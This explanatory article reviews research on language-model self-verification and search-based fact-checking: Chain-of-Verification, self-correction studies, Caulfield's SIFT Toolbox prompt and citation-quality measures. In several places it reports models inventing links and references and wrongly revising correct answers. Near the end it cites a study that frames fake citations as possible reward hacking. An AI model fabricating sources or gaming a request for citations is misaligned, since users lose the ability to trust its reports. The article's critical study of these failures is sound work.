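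Correcting facts along the way did not always improve the final answer. On 52 tasks such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, accuracy was 83% without a check and 80% with database-backed correction, a difference that could be chance. An audit of 205 flagged claims found that 203 had no bearing on the answer, and the program didn't check the arithmetic that followed. When the team added a check on the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%. A verification prompt that lists every claim in a draft can likewise lead the model to check background facts and skip the calculation the user asked for.

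### Facts the model never learned and facts it recalls unreliably

Polat and colleagues argue that self-checking fails because a model cannot supply a fact it never learned. If it never learned the formula of a recent drug, a second question about it only produces another guess.

One experiment gave the models a warning but no fact to correct the answer with. A detector compared eight answers to the same question and flagged an answer if they disagreed. On formation energies, this raised the share of errors detected from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate did not improve. Only 46% of the answers that the models rewrote after a flag were correct, and the detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers. In the equation, r_d had risen, but r_p was low and φ was very high.

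The argument is weaker for facts that the model has learned but doesn't always produce. In the Wikipedia experiment by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered roughly half of the stored facts that the models could not recall without it, but at most 20% of facts that showed no sign of being stored. Reasoning helped most with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but without reasoning it could recall only 63% of the stored rare facts and 85% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

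Results from multiple-choice questions support the same conclusion. When the correct answer was among the options, most of the models did no worse on reverse questions, such as the one that gives the club and asks for the band in the Oasis example, than on forward ones. These models could therefore recognize facts that they had failed to produce.

The chemistry experiment itself gives evidence of unreliable recall. Polat's team had each model answer eight times and kept the top-ranked answer, which cut formation-energy errors from 31% to 21%, compared with 24% for database-backed correction. Ranking can only choose a value that the model has produced, so the correct value must often have been among the eight. The database did better on molecular formulas, where many errors concerned obscure compounds.

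A user usually can't tell which kind of fact is involved. Disagreement between answers shows that the model is unsure, but either answer may be correct, or neither, so it is a better reason to mark a claim as unconfirmed than to replace it. Extra reasoning can also introduce invented facts. Gekhman and colleagues could raise accuracy by favouring attempts whose intermediate facts were all true, but this requires a way to check those facts.

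### Why the first Chain-of-Verification tests went better

In the original experiments with Llama 65B, the procedure roughly doubled the precision of lists of politicians, but it did little in chemistry. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute the earlier success to the type of answer. A list can be split into separate names, and checking one person's birthplace is easier than producing the whole list. A question about a compound's formation energy has a single value as its answer, and the obvious verification question repeats the original.

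The models also started with different error rates. In Llama's lists, 83% of the names were wrong, so they had few correct names to lose. The newer models in the chemistry test started with error rates of 6–31%.

Lists have another advantage, which is that the model can delete a wrong name without knowing the right one. The equation leaves this out because it covers only claims that remain after the check. Suppose the weak self-check from the first table deletes every claim it flags. It removes 110 of the 220 wrong claims and 234 of the 780 correct ones, leaving 656 claims, of which 110 are wrong. The error rate falls from 22% to 16.8%, whereas rewriting claims with the same self-check raised it to 24.5%.

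Deleting doubtful claims raises precision whenever the check removes a larger share of the wrong claims than of the correct ones, whatever the starting error rate. But it also lowers recall, and here the user loses 30% of the correct claims. Labelling doubtful claims "(unconfirmed)" avoids that loss but leaves the reader to decide whether to trust them.

Deletion can't explain why Llama also supplied some missing answers to the questions with several short answers, but unreliable recall can.

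### The dispute over self-correction

Well before the chemistry study, several papers reported large gains from having a model criticize and revise its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The model therefore reconsidered only its wrong answers and could not spoil a correct one, which amounts to setting φ to zero. On a multiple-choice question, telling the model to try again also rules out the option it chose.

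The Google DeepMind team repeated the tests with and without the answer key on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After one self-check | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9 | 75.1 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5 | 91.5 | 97.5 |
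| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 85.5 |

GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so a request to find problems pushes the model towards another option. The wording of the request also mattered. On 200 word problems, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% (seven fewer correct answers) when the prompt asked it to report serious problems, but only to 91.0% (one fewer) when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. For Llama 2, the milder wording reduced accuracy much less on word problems but more on everyday knowledge, so no wording was safest in every case.

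Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In a task that required text containing a set of given words, an earlier paper reported that self-correction raised scores from 44% to 67%, but its first prompt did not state the requirement clearly. When Huang's team stated it at the start, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. An instruction that appears only in the checking step may belong in the original request.

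There are also better uses of extra computation than self-criticism. One round of self-checking took three calls and lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the word problems by just under one point. Self-consistency, which here meant sampling three answers and taking the majority, raised the accuracy of a slightly earlier version of the same model from 76.7% to 82.5%.

Kamoi and colleagues then surveyed the field up to May 2024 and found no study that showed reliable gains from a model's own prompted feedback on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as lists that break into separate claims. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, or after fine-tuning on large amounts of data. They identify feedback as the bottleneck, because models can usually revise an answer once they have reliable information about what is wrong with it. The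 chemistry results qualify this for factual questions, where knowing that a value is wrong doesn't help unless the model can also find the right one.

### Newer tests of a second look

More recent experiments have found clear gains, mainly on puzzles. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models from Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One task was satisfiability, in which the model must assign "true" or "false" to a set of variables so that every condition in a list holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, one condition at a time.

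On these puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. The other models also improved, and none spoiled more than 2.1% of its answers. As with the bat-and-ball puzzle, the question contains everything needed to reject a wrong answer.

The results were different on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11% to 13.5%, although it changed 77% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12% of its wrong ones. Its score rose only because 89% of its first answers were wrong, just above the 86% at which gains and losses would balance at these rates. A model that mostly guessed both times could produce much the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 34.2% to 35.4%, which is consistent with 17 answers corrected and 15 spoiled out of 161.

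A third set, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, contains many kinds of reasoning task. Averaged over the models, rechecking raised scores by 16 points on "who lives in which house" logic puzzles and 13 points on calculations with times. It lowered them by 2.5 points on questions about sport and 4.3 on film recommendations. Two language models rated how easy each task is to check, and gains tended to be larger on the tasks they rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

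Some of these gains may have arisen because the first prompt left little room for reasoning. For the open-ended tasks in this set, it called the model a "precise short-answer engine" and asked for the exact word or number. The model could then reason at length in the critique that followed. Stav and colleagues made sure the second prompt contained no new information about the task, but the extra room to reason could still have helped.

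*Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) reports much larger gains but raises a similar doubt. DeepSeek-v3.2 answered 12,032 exam questions with ten options each, and a program asked again when the model's probabilities showed that it was unsure. This happened on 61% of the questions and raised accuracy from 60.7% to 84.0%. Asking again on every question gave 84.4%, so selecting the uncertain answers saved computation, but there was no overall harm for it to prevent.

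The first attempts were surprisingly weak. Sun's comparison table lists 72.6% for GPT-4o, a much older model, when it reasoned step by step. Sun also tried the wording of the second prompt alone, and it scored below the first attempts, so the wording was not enough by itself. But this control gave the model no earlier answer to reconsider, so the prompt was an odd one. The experiment shows that a second attempt can improve on a poor first one, but not how much it would improve on a good one.

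### Whether judging is easier than answering

All these methods depend on the model's ability to judge an answer. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks. They accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and they miss small errors in solutions that are nearly right. Such a checker rarely changes a correct answer to a wrong one but also detects few errors, so both terms of the equation change little. The paper also reports that explicit criteria improve the judgments, which supports checking each condition separately.

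*Hard2Verify* (2025) found the opposite on difficult open-ended mathematics. Three models judged every step of their own solutions, and their judgments were compared with human marks for the same steps. The share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share they had got right when solving. Accepting every step would have made these two shares equal, so the models must have caught more errors than they wrongly rejected correct steps. This shows a real ability to check, but doing better than accepting everything is a low bar, and the result concerns steps that a reader can follow and test.

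According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), logic and mathematics problems are easier to verify than questions that depend on remembered facts, and they gain more from verification. Models also tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own reasoning. The paper recommends a verifier that reasons differently from the model that produced the answer, and advises against using strong reasoning models to check themselves.

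### Models that already recheck their answers

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often recheck a result without being told to. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this rechecking. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, found where each solution first reached an answer, and treated everything after that point as rechecking.

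More than 90% of the rechecks left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most of the models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Rechecking took up 17–48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more errors to find. Stopping early cut the reasoning text by about a quarter and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

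These models may still be able to notice mistakes, despite the low rate of correction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several open-weight models. The models often corrected the errors as they went on, even without special training in long reasoning. But as in Tsui's experiments, the models might never have made the planted mistakes themselves. By the time a reasoning model has settled on a wrong answer of its own, it has usually missed the error more than once. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training can improve this.

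Telling reasoning models to think step by step improves their answers to factual questions only slightly. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to trivia questions and real search queries for four reasoning models, which raised scores by an average of 0.8 points. The reasoning that the models did without being asked added 6.9 points in the three models where the researchers could switch it off. GPT-5.2 rose from 90.8% to 91.5% on trivia and from 57.0% to 58.1% on search queries. On mathematics, the instruction raised GPT-5.2's score by 1.2 points but slightly lowered the scores of the other three models.

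This instruction contains no checking steps, so its results are only indirect evidence about verification prompts, but they do show that recent models get most of the benefit of extra reasoning by default. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in the tests by Stav and colleagues, likewise gained only 1 to 1.5 points from an explicit critique on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where more than 80% of its first answers were already correct. In the chemistry experiment, GPT-5.5 made only 18 of the 248 errors that the four models made without a check, so even a perfect self-check would have had little to correct.

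A verification prompt has more room to help a reasoning model when the answer is long. The tests on reasoning models used problems with one short answer, which the model can recheck repeatedly as it reasons. A biography may contain a dozen dates and names that the model writes down once and doesn't revisit. Asking about each one separately would at least make the model consider it again, and the model can delete or label a doubtful date without knowing the right one. Stav's team says it did not test long-form writing, and the biography results for Chain-of-Verification come from models without this kind of reasoning.

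## Checking claims against search results and databases

Retrieval fetches documents or database records for the model to use, so it can supply facts that the model never learned and couldn't recheck from memory. Few questions come with a database of reference values like the one in the chemistry study, so most people who want outside evidence rely on web search. The model then has to decide what to search for, which pages to trust and whether a page settles the claim.

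### Adding search to the prompt

The revised prompt needs only a few changes for a chatbot that can search the web. The model drafts an answer and lists its claims as before, then follows these steps for each claim:

1. Write a search query that names the subject and the kind of fact. Leave out the draft's version of the fact.
2. Choose one or two results that state the fact itself. Prefer an original document, or a source that explains how it knows, to a page that only repeats the claim.
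3. Copy the sentence that bears on the claim and give the link.
4. Compare that sentence with the claim and write "supports", "contradicts" or "does not settle it".
5. Keep a claim that the source supports. Correct a claim that a reliable source contradicts. Write "(unconfirmed)" after any other claim.

In the Forth Bridge example, the draft wrongly named Thomas Bouch as the designer. The query "Forth Bridge designer" should lead to pages about Fowler and Baker, but "Thomas Bouch Forth Bridge" would bring up pages about his abandoned design for the same crossing, which a careless reader could take as support for the draft. Step 3 guards against a similar mistake. A page about the dangers of building the bridge may look relevant to the number of deaths, but if it gives no number, there is no sentence to copy and the claim stays unconfirmed.

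Leaving the draft's answer out of the query gives some of the benefit of checking the claim separately from the draft. But the draft is still in the model's context when it reads the results, so it can influence how the model interprets them. The wording above combines ideas from several published procedures, and nobody has tested the combination.

### When to search, and for which claims

The model can also search before it drafts, so that it writes from documents instead of memory. This helps most on subjects that its training data barely covers, but the model can copy errors from the documents into the draft. If it searches after drafting, each query can target one claim, but the model can miss important facts that the draft left out.

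Some systems search both before and after drafting. Joseph (2026) describes one, CoVe-RAG+, in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It fetches engineering documents before drafting, checks each claim in the draft against them, and searches again if its confidence in a check is low. Joseph compared CoVe-RAG+ with searching only before drafting, but not with searching only afterward.

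Searching for every claim takes time and computation, so a prompt may limit searches to the doubtful ones. In *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, Zhang and Gao (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 to report whether it was confident of the answer to each checking question, and a program searched Google only when it reported that it was not. GPT-3.5 generated 934 questions for 200 news claims and reported confidence on 690, so the program searched for only about a quarter of them. The F1 score was 54.4%, compared with 49.8% with no searches and 55.4% with a search for every question. A quarter of the searches therefore produced about four fifths of the gain, although with 200 claims these differences amount to only a few verdicts.

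The approach fails when the model is confidently wrong. Mike Caulfield, an expert on teaching people to judge online information, gives an example in *Rewinder*, which introduces a prompt for checking AI answers about films. In an AI summary of *Working Girl*, the heroine impersonates her boss and finds a written proposal. In the actual film, she keeps her own name, only pretends to be an executive, and finds voice notes. Caulfield points out that these errors are easy to overlook because such details are typical of similar films. A model that wrote them because they are typical may also be confident that they are correct.

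The Rewinder prompt therefore checks every fact, which would use up a free account's allowance almost at once. Searching for everything makes sense when a small error matters or the answer is short. For a long answer, a user might have the model search for all the claims that affect a decision and any others it marks as doubtful.

### SIFT Toolbox and Deep Background

Caulfield has also written a much longer procedure for checking claims with search. It builds on SIFT, a method that he developed for students and that many universities teach. Panke, in *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*, an interview with Caulfield, sets out its four steps:

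- Stop, and ask whether you know the source and what reputation it and the claim have.
- Investigate the source, to learn about its expertise and its agenda.
- Find better coverage, either the best source on the topic or several that show where experts agree.
- Trace the claim, quotation or picture back to its original context.

The prompt was first called SIFT Toolbox and later Deep Background. In *Mike Caulfield /projects/*, Caulfield dates it to March 2025 and calls it a "contextualization prompt", not a fact-checking prompt. He told Panke that much misinformation consists of accurate facts that don't show what the person sharing them thinks they show. Checking each fact alone would miss this.

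The full text of the prompt appears in Caulfield's *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released*. The prompt does not label its instructions with the four SIFT steps, but the instructions correspond roughly to the steps as follows.

| SIFT step | Closest instructions in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Stop | Offer the user a list of options first. Before the first table of sources, propose four searches and let the user choose or change them. |
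| Investigate the source | Rate each source from 1 to 5, add a note about what kind of source it is, and flag state-controlled media. |
| Find better coverage | Look for sources that conflict, put them in a table, then search for more and update it. |
| Trace to the original | Give priority to original documents. For a photograph, look for a captioned version in an archive and link to it. |

On the fixed rating scale, original documents get 5, Wikipedia gets 3 or 4 as a starting point, and unverified social media posts get 1 or 2, though the model may use them to show what people are saying. The model also has to classify the evidence and apply a question suited to each type. For personal testimony, for example, the question is whether the person was there and is a reliable witness.

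When sources disagree, the prompt tells the model to favour original documents if their meaning is clear, and to consider each source's closeness to the event and possible biases. The model must state the disagreement openly and, if the evidence is inconclusive, default to the best-supported position. These rules can conflict. For many years the accepted death toll for the Forth Bridge was 57, until local historians re-examined the records and raised it to 73. A preference for sources close to the event would favour the older number, although the later research was more thorough. Stating the disagreement is the most useful rule in a case like this, because it lets the reader see both numbers and where they came from.

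Caulfield wrote the prompt for Claude 3.7. He found that ChatGPT 4.5 was less consistent and often invented links. *Deep Background GPT Released* describes his later version, which anyone could open in ChatGPT without pasting in the prompt. ChatGPT limits the length of such instructions, so he cut them from about 3,300 words to 1,100 and dropped everything about analysing images. He designed this version for OpenAI's o3 and warned that other models would make far more errors, calling the output from GPT-4o "an absolute mess". By the time of Panke's interview, he recommended the full prompt for paid versions of Claude and for ChatGPT 5. The same instructions can evidently work well with one model and badly with another, so his results with o3 and Claude 3.7 are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

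### What a session produces

A session starts with a claim of a sentence or two. One of Caulfield's examples is a report that playing chess improves performance in other school subjects. The model searches and returns a table of facts it labels as verified, a table of errors with corrections, and an assessment of the sources, with links throughout. The full prompt also includes instructions to provide a corrected version of the original text, an overall verdict and a research tip. The user can go straight to the corrected version.

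In the chess case, the research did not support the claim about other subjects, but a section headed "Potential leads" pointed to promising effects on children's self-worth and confidence in their own abilities. Caulfield told Panke this made him think he had framed the question too narrowly. He also removed a section that gave a fact-checker's likely verdict, because people focused on it and paid less attention to the context.

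After the first results, Caulfield advises typing "another round". The model then looks for one source that conflicts with the majority view, one that supports it and one that gives a completely different answer. In *How structuring AI-assisted search as a "narrated exploration" got better answers*, Caulfield adds that the model may pair a search for evidence that the claim is true with a search for evidence that it is false. It should then write a short update on what changed, or write that the round mostly confirmed the earlier results. Typing "context report" then produces a summary.

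The second round also helps the user decide when to stop. If good evidence for one side remains easy to find while evidence for the other becomes scarce and weak, further searching is unlikely to change the conclusion. When Caulfield asked whether five walnuts a day improve memory, the first round focused on individual studies. The second looked at who had paid for them, which made the claim look more doubtful. When he asked whether the snow in *The Wizard of Oz* was asbestos, the first round made this seem nearly certain, but the second found evidence that it may have been crushed gypsum. Caulfield's *Contact / About* describes the second round as overturning the earlier conclusion.

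Requiring a source for each side is risky because almost any claim has a supporter somewhere online. The prompt partly addresses this by telling the model to point out when low-quality sources disagree with high-quality ones. The user still depends on the model to rate those sources sensibly.

### Caulfield's own tests

Before releasing SIFT Toolbox, Caulfield ran the prompt on nearly 1,000 questions and claims and checked every line of the output for about 150 of them. Testing on this scale can reveal problems a casual user would miss. He told Panke that with Gemini 2.5, the invented links began around the tenth or eleventh link in a response, so someone who clicked on only the first few would have thought the prompt worked.

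These tests don't show how much the prompt improves on an ordinary request to search and check. Caulfield wrote the prompt, chose the claims and judged the output himself. He reports that its summaries were better than the alternatives on more than 500 items, but gives no scores. He called the ChatGPT version "largely" non-hallucinating, meaning that it did not make things up, but said it could still confuse or misinterpret what it found.

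There appears to be no independent evaluation of either version. Fryer (2025), an educator, used the prompt to check a viral post claiming that 30,000 students in Charlotte had walked out of school to protest immigration raids. This example shows how to use the prompt, but one claim isn't enough to tell how often its conclusions are right.

Some of Caulfield's later tests suggest that the exact instructions for a second round may matter less than having one. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he reports more than 1,000 tests of AI Mode, Google's search chatbot, scored by a grading program he built. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average, even "What should a person know about this issue?" Asking for the evidence for and against a claim was the most useful for his purposes. He gives no figures here either, but a fair test of "another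 round" would have to compare it with a simple neutral follow-up.

### News claims

Zhang and Gao's method, HiSS, uses four worked examples to show the model how to split a news claim into smaller claims, write questions about each one and search when it is unsure. Their experiment is old for this field, but it comes closer than most to separating the effect of these steps from the effect of the search results.

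One test claim was that Donald Trump "has said he loves war, 'including with nukes'". A human fact-checker had rated it half true. An ordinary step-by-step prompt led the model to invent speeches in which Trump said he loved war, and to rate the claim true. With HiSS, the model considered the parts about war and nuclear weapons separately. The search results showed that Trump had said he loved war "in a certain way", but that his remark on nuclear weapons was about whether Japan should have them. The model then rated the claim half true.

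Zhang and Gao tested the method on two sets of claims that professional fact-checkers had rated, one with three possible labels and one with six. Their program filtered out pages from fact-checking sites so the model could not copy the published verdict.

| F1 (%) | 200 claims, three labels | 1,251 claims, six labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, no search | 48.5 | 27.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no search | 44.4 | 23.7 |
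| Step-by-step reasoning, one search with the whole claim | 49.2 | 25.4 |
| ReAct, in which the model alternates reasoning with its own searches | 49.8 | 31.0 |
| HiSS without search | 49.8 | not reported |
| HiSS with search | 53.9 | 37.5 |

(The 54.4% quoted earlier for HiSS comes from the text of the paper and appears to describe the same run as the 53.9% here.)

On the smaller set, the HiSS steps without search scored 1.3 points more than a direct verdict, a search with the whole claim but without those steps scored 0.7 more, and steps and search together scored 5.4 more. The most likely explanation is that splitting the claim helped mainly by producing better searches. A complicated claim makes a poor query, but searching for a question about one part of the claim can find a page that answers that question. Removing only the splitting lowered the score by 1.5 points, and removing only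 the questions lowered it by 2.9.

With 200 claims, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. The gains on the larger set are more convincing, but Zhang and Gao did not report results without search for that set. Their review of 40 wrong verdicts also suggests that better checking has limits. Only 5% of the HiSS errors involved invented facts and 13% involved overlooked parts of the claim, so more than four fifths had some other cause.

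### The effect of better evidence

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, varied the evidence instead of the steps. They gave 15 models political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and measured how well the models reproduced the ratings. In the main comparison, they used 6,137 claims and scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, which has a maximum of 1.

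Without outside evidence, ordinary models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised the score by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but the Gemini models did worse with search than without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its answers, which suggests it rarely found anything useful.

DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. The researchers conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it.

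The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 96% of the claims the database returned the right summary among its first three results. A model could do very well by copying the rating from the matching summary. The gain from web search has the same problem, since GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. The study shows that models can make good use of an existing fact-check, but not that they can weigh raw evidence about a new claim. Zhang and Gao's filter made their test harder in this respect, and probably closer to what a user faces when nobody has checked the claim yet.

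### Medical claims

In *Step-by-Step Fact Verification System for Medical Claims with Explainable Reasoning*, Vladika, Hacajová and Matthes (2025) tested a similar procedure on health claims. The model wrote up to five questions about a claim, one after another, and answered them from web search results or from memory. It stopped when it judged it had enough evidence, then labelled the claim "supported" or "refuted". The claims came from questions by the public (HealthFC), posts on Twitter (CoVERT) and medical research papers (SciFact).

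| F1 (%) | HealthFC (327 claims) | CoVERT (264 claims) | SciFact (693 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, best result | 76.5 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, steps with web search | 79.6 | 85.9 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, steps from memory | 80.8 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Answering "supported" every time | 76.4 | 85.7 | 79.4 |

The paper reports that its procedure improves on the earlier system by 3.4 to 4.9 points. The earlier system used DeBERTa, a smaller and older kind of model, so the improvement may come from the new model rather than the steps. Asking GPT-4o mini for an immediate verdict on the same claims would have tested this directly, but the paper reports no such run.

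The last row of the table isn't from the paper. It shows how a system that always answers "supported" would score, calculated from the share of supported claims in each set. This assumes that "supported" is the positive label, as the published precision figures suggest. Such a system would have scored almost as well as the best earlier result on HealthFC and better than it on CoVERT. The new procedure's 85.9% on CoVERT is hardly better than always answering "supported". The procedure clearly beats both that baseline and the best earlier result only on SciFact.

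Comparing web search with memory is more informative, because the model and the steps stay the same. Search raised GPT-4o mini's score by 4.6 points on SciFact and 1.9 on CoVERT, but lowered it by 1.2 on HealthFC. Llama 3.1 gained 6.9 points on HealthFC and 6.3 on CoVERT, but less than one point on SciFact. Vladika and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini already contained much of the knowledge needed to check the common health claims. If so, search would help most with specialized claims, or with a model that contains less knowledge.

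### Chain-of-Verification with retrieval

Joseph's CoVe-RAG+ combines Chain-of-Verification with retrieval. The paper first appeared at an engineering conference in August 2025, and Joseph posted it online in September 2026. On engineering questions, the paper reports factual accuracy scores of 55.9 for Chain-of-Verification alone, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the two together. If these scores are right, adding checking steps to retrieval raised the score by 10.6 points.

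Joseph's three scores are identical, to the decimal place, to those that Dhuliawala's team published in 2023 for no check, the joint form and factor+revise on biographies written by Llama 65B. Joseph used different models and questions, so three exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Unless someone can explain or reproduce the scores, they should not count as evidence.

In a separate test, five mechanical engineers rated 100 answers for accuracy and gave the combined system an average of 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for Chain-of-Verification alone. The combined system had more steps and more documents, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Joseph also fine-tuned the models on engineering material, so the result doesn't show what a prompt could achieve by itself.

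The best evidence about the steps therefore still comes from Zhang and Gao's work with GPT-3.5. It suggests that steps and search help more together than separately, but newer models may be able to write good search queries without instructions.

### How a search-based check goes wrong

A model can summarize a source accurately and still be wrong if the source is wrong. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong*, discusses an example from Caulfield in which Google's AI Mode usually recognized misinformation about a photograph but sometimes accepted it. In the failed attempts, the model correctly summarized web pages that contained the misinformation. A prompt that only tells the model to cite a source for every claim would not catch this error, because the false claim has a source.

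Rating the sources helps, but a generally reliable source can still be wrong about a particular point, and a selection of reliable sources can be unbalanced. In the PolitiFact study, the sources that the GPT models cited were mostly reliable by the standards of the rating company NewsGuard, but their audiences leaned left. DeVerna and colleagues could not tell whether this came from the models, the search tools or the range of sources available online.

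The wording of a search can also assume the claim it is meant to test. "Why does chess improve maths scores?" is likely to return pages that explain an improvement, whether or not there is one, while "Effect of chess lessons on maths scores" leaves the answer open. Models with search are not good at noticing false assumptions. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports that GPT-5 correctly answered only 19% of questions with false premises, when random guessing among the six options would give about 17%. Grok 4 scored 70%. Neutral wording reduces the risk, and so does Caulfield's pairing of opposite searches.

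Another common error is to accept a page that matches the topic but not the claim. In the same tests, this accounted for 32.7% of the models' errors, while failure to find the right information accounted for 38.8%. A classroom example in Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* shows how easily people can make the same mistake. A news story seems to show that chocolate improves memory, but the highlights of the original study mention only flavanols, compounds found in cocoa. A model that searches for "chocolate memory study" will find the right paper but may still draw the wrong conclusion. Copying the relevant sentence, as in step 3 of the search prompt, makes the difference between "chocolate" and "flavanols" easier to see.

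Stopping too early can leave any of these errors in place. In the example Willison describes, AI Mode accepted the misinformation about the photograph until it was asked for the evidence on both sides. Its second answer first found a strong case for each side, then concluded that the photograph was a fake. Another suggestion is to ask for the most recent information and whether it changes the analysis. More rounds take more time and won't help if every available page repeats the same mistake, so a sensible rule is to stop when a search for opposing evidence finds nothing new of good quality.

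Finally, Vladika and colleagues found that the model sometimes chose the wrong label even when the evidence it had retrieved pointed to the right one, apparently because it relied on what it had learned in training. It also sometimes generated several detailed questions about one part of a claim and never checked the rest. Using one query per claim should prevent these gaps. Wrong labels are harder to prevent, but if the prompt has the model print the copied sentence next to its verdict, a user can at least see when the two don't match.

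## Making the answer easy for a reader to check

A prompt can also ask the model to show the supporting sentence beside each claim in its final answer. This makes errors easier to find, even if the answer is no more accurate.

### A format for the answer

These instructions can follow the last step of the search prompt:

1. Put one factual claim in each sentence.
2. After each claim, give the title, publisher and link of a source that you have opened.
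3. Copy the exact sentence that supports the claim.
4. Give the date of the source and, if it is different, the date that the information describes.
5. Mark your confidence as high, medium or low, with the reason in a few words.
6. End with a list of everything you could not confirm.

Take the answer "The Forth Bridge, designed by John Fowler and Benjamin Baker, opened in 1890 and cost 73 workers their lives." In the new format it might look like this, with imaginary sources and quotations:

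| Claim | Source and date | Supporting sentence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge. | Engineering encyclopedia, 2021 | "Fowler and Baker designed the bridge." | High: independent sources agree |
| The bridge opened in March 1890. | Newspaper, March 1890 | "The Forth Bridge opened yesterday." | High: report from the time |
| Building it cost 73 workers their lives. | Local history society, 2012 | "We found records of 73 deaths." | Medium: older books give 57 |

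Not confirmed: whether the 73 include workers who died of their injuries after leaving the site.

A single link after the original sentence could refer to all three facts or only to the number of deaths, and splitting the sentence removes that doubt. The exact quotation probably saves the most time, because a reader can open the page and search for those words. If they aren't there, the model has altered or invented them, or the page has changed.

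Illingworth, who found the false summary of his own paper, publishes a prompt in which he also asks for exact sentences. He adds instructions to point out where the answer describes a cause but the source found a correlation, and to flag any point that comes from a paper's limitations section. In his use, invented references have almost disappeared, but some summaries still claim more than the source does. He cites a 2026 study of six models and 100 articles in which extra instructions in the prompt could reduce false claims about causes.

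Dates matter because a well-sourced answer can become outdated. In an experiment on how people use chatbots, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname, but soon after the experiment ended, Guyana ranked first in updated sources.

The format sets no minimum number of sources because a quota can lead the model to invent some. Aljamaan and Malki (2024) asked six early chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical prompts. One chatbot gave none. Of the 500 references from the others, 62% were irrelevant to the prompt and 34% had invented titles. A request for citations might also produce more false ones by making the answer longer. To separate the effect of length from that of asking for citations, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares a request for at least two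 academic citations with a request that asks for an equally long answer but doesn't mention sources.

### Two measures of citation quality

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define two measures:

citation recall = factual statements that their citations fully support / all factual statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

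Citation precision and citation recall compare an answer only with the pages it cites, whereas ordinary precision and recall compare it with the truth.

| Statement | Its citations | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two, each supporting all of it | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 2 | One, supporting all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | Two, each supporting a different half | Yes | 2 of 2 |
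| 4 | One, on the same topic but without the fact | No | 0 of 1 |
| 5 | None | No | – |

Citation recall is 3 of 5 (60%) and citation precision is 5 of 6 (83%). Deleting statements 4 and 5 would bring both to 100%.

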